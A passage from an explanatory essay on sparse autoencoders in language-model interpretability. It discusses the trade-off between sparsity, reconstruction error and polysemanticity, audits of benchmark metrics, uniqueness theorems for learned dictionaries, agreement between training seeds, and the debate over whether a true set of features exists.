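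Mencattini and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs on 20 concepts in six dimensions, where the concept directions could not all be perpendicular. They added a penalty on polysemanticity and varied its strength. Penalizing polysemanticity more strongly, to favor purer latents, again raised the reconstruction error or the L0. The conflict therefore doesn't depend on perpendicular concepts, although the exact formulas do.

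### Joint occurrence or correlation

Chanin and colleagues attributed hedging to correlations between features. Mencattini and colleagues call correlation "at best a proxy", because their inequality contains only the probabilities that concepts occur together.

The correlation between $i$ and $j$ does not determine whether merging them beats keeping $j$ alone. If $i$ is present on 60 percent of inputs and $j$ on 70 percent, independently, their correlation is zero, but $i$ accompanies $j$ 60 percent of the time, so merging does better. If instead $j$ is present on 10 percent of inputs and $i$ on 4 percent, always with $j$, their correlation is 0.61, but $i$ accompanies only 40 percent of $j$'s occurrences, so merging does worse.

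We can't learn much about SAEs on language models from either case. Merging independent concepts helps only if $i$ is present in more than half of inputs, whereas SAEs rely on concepts being rare. When $i$ is present in less than half of inputs, the inequality can hold only if the correlation is positive.

The second case assumes that a latent includes a concept fully or not at all. In the hedging experiment, feature 2 accompanied feature 1 only a fifth of the time, so the inequality predicts no merging, yet the trained SAE mixed in some of feature 2. So correlation remains a good explanation for rare features, and the sharp threshold at one half comes from the toy model.

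Mencattini and colleagues conclude that reducing polysemanticity without raising L0 or error requires different training data. This holds for an SAE already on the frontier, but better architectures are still worth pursuing, since Matryoshka SAEs greatly reduced absorption with only slightly worse reconstruction.

### An audit of nine metrics

In a real network no one knows the true directions, so researchers rely on indirect measures of interpretability. Mencattini and colleagues reason that a faithful measure should show the same trade-off. They compare pairs of SAEs in which the first has no more active latents and no more error than the second, and strictly less of at least one. The first SAE should look at least as polysemantic as the second. They calculate the share of pairs in which it looks less polysemantic, which they think should be 0 for a faithful measure and 50 percent by chance.

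Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types on two language models and scored them in *SAEBench*. The table gives their results for Gemma 2 2B.

| Metric | What a good score requires | Violations, TopK | Violations, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | a written description predicts when a latent fires | 89% | 99% |
| Unlearning | suppressing latents removes knowledge of dangerous biology and little else | 76% | 79% |
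| Disentanglement | edits change one fact about an entity and leave others alone | 73% | 86% |
| Spurious correlation removal | removing a few latents rids a classifier of a misleading cue | 61% | 86% |
| Targeted probe perturbation | removing one concept's latents harms only that concept's classifier | 53% | 86% |
| Isolation | edits leave other facts alone | 52% | 78% |
| Absorption | general latents fire wherever they should | 48% | 77% |
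| Splitting | few latents share one concept | 44% | 41% |
| Sparse probing | a few latents suffice to detect a known concept | 35% | 71% |

Automated interpretability does worst, and only splitting stays below 50 percent for both types of SAE. Mencattini and colleagues present passing the test as necessary for measuring polysemanticity.

The theorem doesn't support that reading, because it compares the most monosemantic SAE available within each budget. Suppose a wide SAE has 40 active latents, an error of 2 and a true polysemanticity of 0.2, while a narrow one has 80 active latents, an error of 3 and a polysemanticity of 0.4. The audit would count this pair as a violation. But the wide SAE also fits within the narrow one's budget, so the best polysemanticity under that looser budget is 0.2 or lower, as the theorem requires.

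So even an exact measure of polysemanticity could fail the audit. The 50-feature toy model is nearly an example, because SAEs mixed some features at an L0 of 18 but not at the true L0 of 11. If both reconstruct the activations equally well, the SAE with an L0 of 18 is more polysemantic, and an exact measure would violate the predicted order. No measure can contradict the theorem, though, because it holds for any number computed from an SAE.

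Most of these pairs must compare SAEs with different dictionary sizes, with the wider SAE having the tighter budget. Within one type and dictionary size, fewer active latents normally mean more error, so neither SAE has the tighter budget on both counts. Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, with six L0 targets for each. They found that automated interpretability scores generally rise with dictionary size and are often better at low L0. Because the SAE with the tighter budget is wider and usually sparser, it would tend to get the better score, so the 89 percent largely reflects those two trends.

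### How an interpretability score can mislead

The trends would still favor wide, sparse dictionaries if the score measured monosemanticity. In SAEBench, the language model GPT-4o-mini reads passages on which a latent fires and writes a description of the latent. It then uses the description to predict which of 14 other passages activate the latent. Four of them do, and the other ten are random. The score is the model's accuracy, averaged over 1,000 latents. A judge that always answered "no" would score about 71 percent.

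*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* replaced the weights of a Gemma Scope SAE with random ones and adjusted the threshold to keep L0 near 125. The random SAE scored 0.69, about what the judge could get without a description. The original SAE scored 0.79, only about 0.10 above that baseline.

The same audit shuffled the decoder, so that each latent fired on the same inputs but added another latent's direction to the reconstruction. The interpretability score stayed at 0.79 and the sparse probing score didn't change, because both depend only on when latents fire. The disentanglement score, which requires editing the network's activations, fell from 0.70 to 0.29. A latent can therefore have a perfect description while its decoder direction mixes many concepts, which is the fault that $P$ is meant to measure.

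Automated interpretability also rarely detects the inputs a latent misses, because the positive examples all come from passages on which the latent fired, and random passages rarely contain the concept. Tian, Tian and Hu (*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, 2025) tested for misses by asking a language model to write new texts similar to those that activate a latent. They then measured the latent's sensitivity, defined as how often it fires on the new texts.

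In a Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents, 1,347 of the tested latents had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer. Poor texts did not cause these failures. In a blind comparison, people judged that 79 percent of the texts that failed to activate a latent were indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83 percent of genuine ones.

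Only about 6 percent of the well-described latents had this problem, but Tian and colleagues had to leave out most latents in this SAE, many because they fired too rarely to test. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, both in Gemma Scope and in all seven types of SAE from SAEBench. Widening a dictionary thus makes its latents easier to describe but also makes them miss more of the text they should fire on, as one would expect from splitting and absorption. A researcher who chose the dictionary size by automated interpretability alone would not detect the drop in sensitivity.

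### SAEs with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) examines how much an SAE has to learn to score well. It compares ordinary SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B with three restricted versions. One fixed its decoder directions at random values, another fixed its encoder directions, and a "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

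The soft-frozen SAEs nearly matched the ordinary ones. With 160 active latents, they scored 0.88 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for BatchTopK, and explained 79 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent for JumpReLU. They averaged 0.69 on detecting concepts with a single latent, compared with 0.72 for the ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 on editing facts, compared with 0.72.

These results show that good scores on the metrics don't establish that a dictionary's directions are right, though random directions may still be worse than learned ones. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any perpendicular direction, so training can change it substantially. The encoder of a soft-frozen SAE can also learn when each latent should fire, and two of the four metrics depend only on that.

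The stricter versions performed worse. Completely fixing the decoder lowered the explained variance to 58 percent and the editing score to about 0.6, though single-latent probing could still match an ordinary SAE's. Fixing the encoder gave similar results for variance and editing, and only about 30 percent of the latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the metrics, not a verdict on SAEs.

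Their synthetic experiment bears more directly on the choice of L0. They generated activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with on average 20 present at a time, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 while explaining about two thirds of the variance, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also found almost none. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43 percent and the other SAEs 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common features.

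Setting both numbers correctly was therefore not enough, even with independent features and no hierarchy. The number of active features in this test was a fifth of the number of dimensions, compared with about 7 percent for 160 active latents in Gemma 2 2B. Real activations might be easier in this respect, but no one can confirm that from reconstruction error.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In the larger models, latents from random and trained networks had similar interpretability scores. As a control, they fed a trained network a new random vector for every token, so that the input had no consistent structure, and scores fell close to chance.

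The likely explanation is that text itself is sparse. Any given word is absent from most passages, and a random network can pass this structure on to its activations. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks tended to fire on only one or a few tokens. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. A latent for a single word is monosemantic but reveals little about what the network learned. An L0 that maximises interpretability scores might therefore match the structure of the text better than that of the network's computation.

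### Metrics that disagree about L0

Karvonen and colleagues tested L0 values from about 20 to 1,000 and found that the metrics in SAEBench favour different levels, which suggests that the metrics aren't all imperfect measures of the same underlying quality. Human interpretability often benefits from a low L0, while sparse probing and spurious correlation removal tend to do best at moderate values. Absorption decreases as L0 rises, and disentanglement and targeted probe perturbation do best above 400. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise, but they also argue that combining the metrics into one score would require arbitrary weights. The compromise has the same problem, because it would change if the suite contained more tests of editing or fewer tests of description.

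Some of the disagreement may come from bad metrics. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* tested several of them on synthetic data with known features. At its standard setting, targeted probe perturbation had almost no correlation with how closely the latents matched the true directions. Spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. Sparse probing did much better, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.87 when it used 16 latents. The higher scores that targeted probe perturbation gives at a high L0 are therefore weak evidence for choosing one. Disentanglement also gives higher scores at a high L0, and its results are stable across repeated runs, but it needs a real language model, so no one has checked it against known features.

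Better metrics might also conflict. With the same synthetic data, researchers can directly measure how closely the decoder directions match the true ones and how accurately latents fire when their features are present. As L0 rises, the directions still match closely, but firing accuracy peaks and then declines in most types of SAE. Even when the true features are known, someone who wants directions for steering a model could therefore prefer a higher L0 than someone who wants detectors.

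### Starting from what an explanation needs

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, try to derive the metrics from a purpose instead of collecting them. They want latents to serve as atomic interpretable units, meaning the basic parts to which an explanation assigns responsibility for what a model does. From this they derive five requirements:

- Different latents represent different concepts.
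- The dictionary covers every concept that matters.
- Each latent represents only one concept.
- No latent is dead.
- Few latents are active on any one input.

Four of the requirements together amount to a one-to-one match between latents and concepts, so choosing a list of concepts also fixes the dictionary size at $n_{\text{ideal}}$, the length of that list. An SAE with fewer latents must omit or mix concepts, and one with more must have some dead or redundant latents.

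This makes clear what a correct dictionary size would mean, but it gives no way to find $n_{\text{ideal}}$. Zhang and Wang say that monosemanticity is relative to a set of concepts at a stated level of detail. For example, base64 text is one concept at one level and three at another. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a score that requires neither concept labels nor a separate embedding model. Any such score still depends on some standard for when two inputs count as examples of the same concept.

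Their argument for sparsity is independent of the other four requirements. A dictionary could match the concepts perfectly and still activate a thousand latents on one input, and no person could use an explanation with a thousand terms. This is a good reason to limit L0, but the limit depends on how many terms a person can use. It would be the same for every layer, even if one layer represented ten times as many concepts at once as another. An automated reader might need no such limit.

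Zhang and Wang also object to averaging interpretability equally over latents, since some latents account for much more of the activation than others. They define the dominance of latent $i$ on an input as its share of the total,

$$\rho_i(x)=\frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|},$$

and divide each dictionary into quarters by average dominance. A language model then reads a latent's description and ranks three passages by how strongly they activate it. Guessing would produce the right order one time in six.

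Across more than 600 SAEs, the judge ranked the passages correctly 61.8 percent of the time for the most dominant quarter and 64.1 percent for the rest. This difference was small overall and absent in JumpReLU and Gated SAEs. It was larger in BatchTopK SAEs, with 61.5 percent for the most dominant quarter and 69.9 percent for the least dominant.

A few latents generally dominated more at lower L0. In GPT-2 Small, this was true for 17 of 18 combinations of SAE type and dictionary size. Zhang and Wang leave open whether lowering L0 separates concepts more finely or mainly turns off the weaker latents. If it mainly turns off weaker latents, the average interpretability score could improve while latents that are harder to interpret account for more of each activation.

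## When data determine a unique dictionary

Interpretability scores can't establish that an SAE's latents are the network's features. A proof that only one dictionary fits the activations would be stronger evidence, if the activations are sparse sums of features. A dictionary is identifiable if any other dictionary that fits the data equally well differs only in the order and scale of its directions. These differences don't matter because reordering the directions, or doubling one and halving its coefficients, leaves every reconstruction unchanged.

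### A classical uniqueness theorem

In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) consider examples $x = As$, where the $m$ columns of $A$ are the true directions and $s$ contains their strengths, at most $k$ of which are nonzero. They ask when $A$ is the only dictionary of its size that reproduces every example exactly with at most $k$ active directions.

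One condition is that the directions are distinct enough for each example to have only one such code:

$$As_1 = As_2 \;\Rightarrow\; s_1 = s_2 \quad \text{whenever } s_1 \text{ and } s_2 \text{ have at most } k \text{ nonzero entries.}$$

This is called the spark condition. The four directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ in a plane violate it for $k=2$. The point $(3,1)$ equals both $3(1,0)+(0,1)$ and $2(1,1)+(1,-1)$, and these two codes have no active direction in common. In spaces with at least $2k$ dimensions, almost every choice of directions satisfies the condition.

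The examples must also cover enough combinations of features. For every possible set of $k$ features, $k+1$ examples with random strengths are enough. For example, when $k=2$, examples with features 1 and 2 span one plane, and examples with features 1 and 3 span another. The planes meet only along the direction of feature 1. Any other dictionary that uses two directions per example must produce the same planes, and therefore the same line where they meet.

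For 16,384 features with 50 active at a time, this would take about $10^{148}$ examples. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, show that far fewer combinations are enough if, for each feature, the combinations containing it have only that feature in common. For example, if 100 features are arranged in a 10 by 10 grid and 10 are active at a time, the 20 rows and columns are enough, out of 17 trillion possible sets of ten. The proof still requires a large number of examples of each combination, though a small fraction of the total was usually enough in small simulations.

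Their theorem also allows for noise. If the error on every example is small enough, any dictionary that fits has nearly the right directions. When only one feature is present at a time, the feature directions are perpendicular and all strengths are 1, the squared error must stay below half of each activation's squared length. At one half, a single latent midway between two features can reconstruct both with that error. For larger $k$, the limit depends on the directions and the examples, and there is no known efficient way to calculate it.

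### Dictionaries of other sizes and sparsities

A researcher who doesn't know $m$ or $k$ needs a stronger guarantee. Garfinkle and Hillar provide part of one. Suppose each true feature occurs in $r$ of the covered combinations, and the rival dictionary has $\bar m$ directions, somewhat more than $m$. The rival must still contain at least

$$m-(r-1)(\bar m-m)$$

of the true directions, up to the noise. In the grid example $r=2$, so a dictionary of 110 contains at least 90 of the 100 true directions. If the combinations are instead runs of ten neighbours around a circle, $r=10$ and the guarantee drops to 10. No dictionary with fewer than 100 directions can meet the error limit at this sparsity.

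Garfinkle and Hillar also prove that minimising the total number of active directions, subject to a fixed error limit, recovers the true dictionary under similar conditions. This method doesn't require knowing $k$, and it is close to the rate-distortion rule of choosing the smallest L0 within a tolerance. So that rule can recover true features when activations are sparse sums plus a little noise, the tolerance suits that noise, and the dictionary isn't far too large. The proof doesn't justify a tolerance chosen by convention, such as 10 percent of the variance.

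For exact reconstruction, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* rules out more rival dictionaries. Let $M$ be the true number of features and $K$ the largest number active on any input, and suppose that every combination of $K$ features occurs with sufficiently varied strengths. Then no finite dictionary with suitably distinct directions can reproduce the activations with fewer than $K$ active latents, and one with fewer than $M$ directions needs at least $2K$ active latents. This excludes the degenerate SAE with one latent for every activation, but only because reconstruction must be exact. The theorem doesn't cover dictionaries larger than $M$ that use $K$ or more active latents.

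Two results concern SAEs. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows the number of features to be unknown and identifies the smallest set that explains the data. It assumes that feature directions are nearly perpendicular and that the number of features in each example is limited. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE has a unique best solution, the true one, when features are so rare that hardly any input contains more than one. Current SAEs are far from this condition, with 50 to 200 active latents per input.

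Even if one dictionary is uniquely best at a given setting, the setting may be wrong. Ramírez and Sapiro define the best dictionary separately for each size and each limit on active directions, so it can differ from one setting to another. In the hedging experiment, the best single latent mixed two features, while a pair of latents separated them. Each solution can be unique for its dictionary size, but only the pair is correct. Exact reconstruction would distinguish them, but SAEs trained on language models always leave some error.

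### How activations may violate the conditions

The theorems' $K$ is a maximum, whereas L0 is an average. If a few passages contain 300 features and most contain 50, an SAE that matches the average can't represent the 300-feature passages exactly.

Whether the dictionary is unique depends on the strengths of features as well as their combinations. The colour-and-shape data include every pairing, but each pairing always produces the same activation, so a single latent per pairing can reproduce it perfectly. The theorem would apply if the strengths of colour and shape varied independently. In language, many features rarely or never occur together, which violates any condition that requires every combination. Garfinkle and Hillar's weaker condition can still hold in this case, but it fails for a feature that never occurs without some other feature.

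Nested concepts are such a case. Let $a$ be the direction for "animal", $b$ the direction for "bird", and $z_a$ and $z_b$ their strengths. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* points out that, for any $\lambda \ge 0$,

$$z_a a + z_b b = (z_a+\lambda z_b)\,a + z_b\,(b-\lambda a).$$

With $\lambda=1$, an activation of $2a+b$ becomes $3a+(b-a)$. The reconstruction is exact either way, and because "bird" never occurs without "animal", the same latents fire on the same inputs. The data therefore determine when the latents fire but not the direction of the "bird" latent. Either version can be used to detect birds, but the choice matters for steering the network, because adding $b-a$ to an activation also subtracts the "animal" direction.

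Most SAEs are probably too small to hold every feature, and the paper addresses this too. If an SAE uses the right $K$ and its error is within a constant factor of the best possible, it recovers every feature $i$ whose frequency satisfies

$$p_i \ge C\sum_{j>m} p_j.$$

Features are ordered from most to least common, so the sum covers those beyond the $m$ most common. The result assumes that no feature always accompanies another, though a separate theorem shows that the firing patterns of nested families can be recovered. The guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall as $j^{-2}$, the number of features it covers grows only as $\sqrt m$, so quadrupling the latents doubles it. In the paper's simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share of features than the guarantee covers, and an approximately correct sparsity was often good enough.

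### What training can find

A uniqueness theorem describes the best dictionary, but training may settle on another one. Hillar and Sommer leave open the question of when training converges. In Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic experiment with equally common features, BatchTopK missed almost all of the features that TopK found. The data evidently contained enough information to find them, so BatchTopK's failure came from the training method.

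An SAE's encoder imposes a further limit. Suppose that three features point in directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, and at most two are present, with positive strengths. Every activation then has exactly one correct code. If feature 1 points along the horizontal axis and the activation is $(p,q)$, the strength of feature 1, when present, is

$$p+\frac{|q|}{\sqrt3}.$$

A standard encoder computes $\max(0,\,w_1p+w_2q+c)$ for this latent. Where the latent is active, this value can rise or fall with $q$ but not both, whereas the correct strength rises as $q$ moves away from zero on either side. The encoder therefore gets some codes wrong even if the decoder's directions are perfect.

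In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove that when features outnumber dimensions and two or more can be active at once, no one-layer encoder can recover all the codes that an ideal solver could. The difference is called the amortisation gap because an encoder learns one quick rule for all inputs instead of solving a new problem for each.

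Sparse coding, which searches step by step for the best code for each input, outperformed an SAE on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions and 3 active at a time. Its codes correlated with the true ones over 10 percent better than the SAE's did, and its dictionary was also about 10 percent better.

O'Neill and colleagues added a hidden layer to an SAE's encoder on GPT-2 Small and kept the same L1 weight. L0 fell from 35.7 to 31.1, and the normalised error fell from 0.061 to 0.055. Some of the active latents that an ordinary SAE seems to need therefore result from its simple encoder. In a sample of 500 latents from each SAE, the median interpretability score also rose, from about 0.6 to 0.83. Sparse coding brought no such gain, though they suspect that they had not trained it well enough. But a more powerful encoder may exploit accidental overlaps between directions, as the matching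 pursuit SAEs in *SynthSAEBench* did.

### Training with different random seeds

Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. If the data and training method together determine the dictionary, a different seed should yield nearly the same one.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. An algorithm matched the two SAEs' latents one to one to maximise their average similarity. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times. Only 42 percent of latents were shared. Among nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35 percent of an SAE's latents appeared in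 none of the other eight. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared 30 percent.

Many of the unshared latents were interpretable, although shared latents had better descriptions on average. One unshared latent responded to definite articles and other common words in legal and formal text, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.91. The most similar latent in the other SAE responded to punctuation and short connecting words.

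The overlap fell as the dictionary grew and as $k$ rose, and it increased with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. These differences help reconcile the 42 percent overlap with the 94 percent that Leask and colleagues found on GPT-2 Small, because earlier studies with such high overlap used L1 penalties and smaller dictionaries.

More data also makes SAEs agree more on their latents, long after reconstruction has stopped improving much. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with references trained on 500 million. Reconstruction on Gemma 2 2B was close to the reference throughout, and generally very close from 25 million tokens. By Paulo and Belrose's standard, 2 percent of BatchTopK latents matched the reference at 5 million tokens,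 17 percent at 25 million and 29 percent at 50 million.

These matches may overstate independent agreement. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same position, out of thousands, in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same weights.

### Making dictionaries more stable

*Position* (2025) argues that SAE research should prioritize features that recur across training runs. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that stable directions are not enough, because an SAE's codes can differ even when its dictionary stays exactly the same, much as $(3,1)$ had two codes in the earlier example. They also show that independent runs must nearly agree on both the dictionary and the codes if the SAEs reconstruct accurately, their active latents occur in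 varied combinations, and the directions in those combinations are close to perpendicular.

They tested three changes, each added to the previous one. The first lets latents take negative values and keeps the $k$ with the largest absolute values. The second penalizes similar directions among latents that are likely to be active together. The third replaces the one-layer encoder with a five-step one. All the SAEs had 4,096 latents, 40 of them active. The last two columns compare runs with different seeds, and 1 means perfect agreement.

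| Data | SAE | Squared error | Similarity of directions | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | TopK | 0.447 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Synthetic | With negative values | 0.318 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Synthetic | With penalty | 0.318 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Synthetic | With five-step encoder | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Pythia-160M | With negative values | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
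| Pythia-160M | With penalty | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Pythia-160M | With five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On the synthetic data, the five-step encoder recovered practically the same dictionary and codes in every run. TopK did badly partly because the synthetic features were negative as often as positive, and a TopK SAE needs two latents for such a feature. On Pythia, the five-step encoder again had the lowest error, but its results varied the most between runs. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to training getting stuck. Another possibility is that Pythia's activations are not exactly sparse, so a more flexible encoder can fit the non-sparse remainder in many different ways. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations, but it shows that lower error doesn't always make runs agree more.

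Restricting the dictionary can also produce stability. Nelson and colleagues cite an SAE by Fel and colleagues (2025) that forces each direction to be a weighted average of actual activations, which makes separate runs more alike. This stability is useful for anyone who needs repeatable results, but it is evidence about the network only if there is reason to think that true features obey the restriction.

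### What agreement and disagreement imply

Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs offer a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features a model uses. Their results support this for any single SAE, but a complete list could still exist. If a network has far more features than an SAE has latents, two SAEs can each find a different part of the list. The interpretable latents that appear with only one seed fit this explanation well. Training can also miss features that the data determine, as BatchTopK did in the synthetic experiment.

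SAEs trained from different seeds may also learn the same feature but represent it with different latents. For example, two SAEs might cover the same circle of directions for the days of the week with latents at different points. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues in which unstable latents contributed little to reconstruction and clustered in low-dimensional subspaces that did recur across seeds. In those subspaces, matching individual latents would understate how much the SAEs have in common.

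Agreement between runs is also inconclusive, because different runs can learn the same wrong direction. In the hedging experiment, the mixed direction has the lowest error, so successful training will find it from any seed. A shared seed can also produce matches. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope was trained from the same seed, which casts doubt on a study that matched latents between layers of Gemma 2.

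Agreement across different data or networks is a harder test. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their directions. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, gave at most 15 percent and usually close to none. SAEs with 131,000 latents on two different embedding models had about 11,000 latents with closely matching activity. A shared starting point is unlikely to explain these matches, because the two models' activations have different dimensions. But some could occur because both models processed the same texts.

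Agreement between seeds seems a poor way to choose L0, even though we might expect it to peak at the true setting, where an SAE should find the same features every time. Paulo and Belrose report that this agreement fell as $k$ increased and as the dictionary grew, so maximising it would favour the smallest and sparsest SAE they tried. Taken to its limit, the rule would select a dictionary with one latent, on which every run could agree but which would leave out nearly everything.

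## Whether a true set of features exists

The uniqueness theorems and toy experiments start from a list of true features, but we have no such list for a language model. In 2023 Anthropic's researchers wrote that sparse factorizations of activations sometimes suggested simple hypotheses, but that they were not yet persuaded that these factorizations were the "fundamental truth" of a model "rather than a convenient lens". The question is difficult partly because people mean different things by a true feature. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), researchers have used "feature" for single neurons, directions, SAE latents and parts of circuits, whereas researchers in causal representation learning assume that hidden factors generated the data.

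### Four meanings of "true feature"

A true feature could be any of these:

- a factor that generated the data, such as the day of the week a sentence is about;
- a variable that the network computes with;
- a canonical unit, which belongs to a set that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further;
- a description that people find useful.

A network can represent a factor without computing with it. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2's activations for the seven days of the week lie on a circle, in order. Yet GPT-2 correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and guessing would get 7. It evidently can't use the circle to answer these questions, though it may use it for something else.

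A computed variable may also correspond to nothing in the data. Lewis Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, gives the example of a counter in a program's loop. The counter has a definite role, but someone who saw only the program's inputs and outputs would struggle to say what it meant.

A computed variable also doesn't have to be a canonical unit. If a network computes with a position on a circle, any two perpendicular axes in the circle's plane describe that position equally well, so the network determines the plane but not the choice of axes.

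A latent can be useful to people even if the network that produced the activations doesn't use the distinction it captures. For example, a latent that responds to headlines about protests might help a social scientist predict which headlines attract readers.

The forum post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* proposes a stricter version of the computational meaning, in which true features should be a property of the network's weights that someone could recognise without the full dataset. SAE latents might fail this test. An SAE trained only on legal text would have little reason to learn latents for chess, although the network's weights are the same whatever text the SAE is trained on.

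### The strong feature hypothesis

The most ambitious view, which Smith calls the strong feature hypothesis, combines two claims. The first, the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, is that an activation is entirely a sum of directions. The second is that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. If both are true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the network, and a researcher could check a model for safety by searching the catalogue for dangerous features. L0 and dictionary size would also have correct values, at least for an SAE large enough to hold the whole catalogue.

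Smith wrote the post to argue against this view, but people have had good reasons to find it attractive. At least one risky prediction of the linear hypothesis has succeeded. Early work on a network trained to play Othello seemed to contradict the hypothesis, but Neel Nanda then found the linear representation it predicted. In a 2023 update, Anthropic called this perhaps the strongest evidence so far for the hypothesis.

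SAEs also found many interpretable latents, not just a few convenient examples. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and found latents that responded to the same concept in several languages. Some also responded to images, although the SAEs were trained only on text. Other latents looked like intermediate steps in a computation. For example, when the researchers gave the model a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone and asked how he feels, the two latents with the greatest effect on its preference for "sad" over "happy" were those for wanting to be alone and for sadness.

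This is strong evidence that some features exist as directions. Smith accepts this, but points out that finding many directions with clear meanings doesn't show that the rest of the network works the same way.

### Smith's objections

Smith doubts that the world divides into simple concepts for a network to represent. Is "dog" simple, or is it a compound of breeds? If "greyhound" is also simple, should the network represent it with a separate feature or as a variation on "dog"? This is the same difficulty as feature splitting, but it arises before anyone trains an SAE. It mainly counts against the claim about meaning, because a network could still use a definite set of directions that don't match English words.

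A direction's meaning may also depend on where the network uses it. Smith examined how small Pythia models handle relative clauses and found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. Many of these latents looked more specific on the examples that activated them most. Smith concludes that a latent's meaning is its use in the network, and that this use need not be the same everywhere. If so, a catalogue with one description per latent is incomplete even when the directions are right.

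The most far-reaching objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argues that a system can know something tacitly, by being disposed to act in a certain way, without storing the knowledge as a separate item. For example, a chess program might prefer one move to another because of a long search through possible continuations, and its state may contain the decision but no single item that represents the reason for it. Dennett also argues that some knowledge has to be tacit. If a player had to consult an internal rule to move a knight, they would need further knowledge to apply that rule, and this regress has to end in knowledge that isn't stored as a rule.

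In a later review of the post, Smith called this regress fatal to any version of the hypothesis that includes monosemanticity, and wrote that the title should have said "is wrong".

The regress is a weaker objection to a claim about activations alone. A defender can reply that features are only the network's variables and that the weights do the computing. A list of features then wouldn't explain how the network recognises Arabic, but each activation could still be a sum of a definite number of features. The regress therefore leaves open whether there is a correct L0, even though it rules out understanding a network just by reading a list of its features.

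Smith also argued in the comments that a true set of features should produce some abrupt change as researchers vary an SAE's settings, and knew of no evidence for one even in toy models. That overstates the case, because Anthropic found a bounce at the true number of factors in synthetic data, but no one has reported one for a language model. Smith still considers SAEs useful for exploration and approximation, and finds a weaker hypothesis more defensible, that directions are the network's main internal format but needn't have meanings people can understand.

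### Choosing a dictionary for a purpose

Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and using whichever suits the task. This advice doesn't rule out canonical units, and they say they are uncertain whether such units exist. Their evidence concerns what SAEs find, so another method might still find them.

The task-relative view works best when performance on the task can be measured. Someone who wants to detect spam can compare ten SAEs on labelled messages and keep the one that performs best. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't identify the right SAE size for a given task. The view is also less helpful to someone who wants to know what a network is doing but has no labelled answers to check against.

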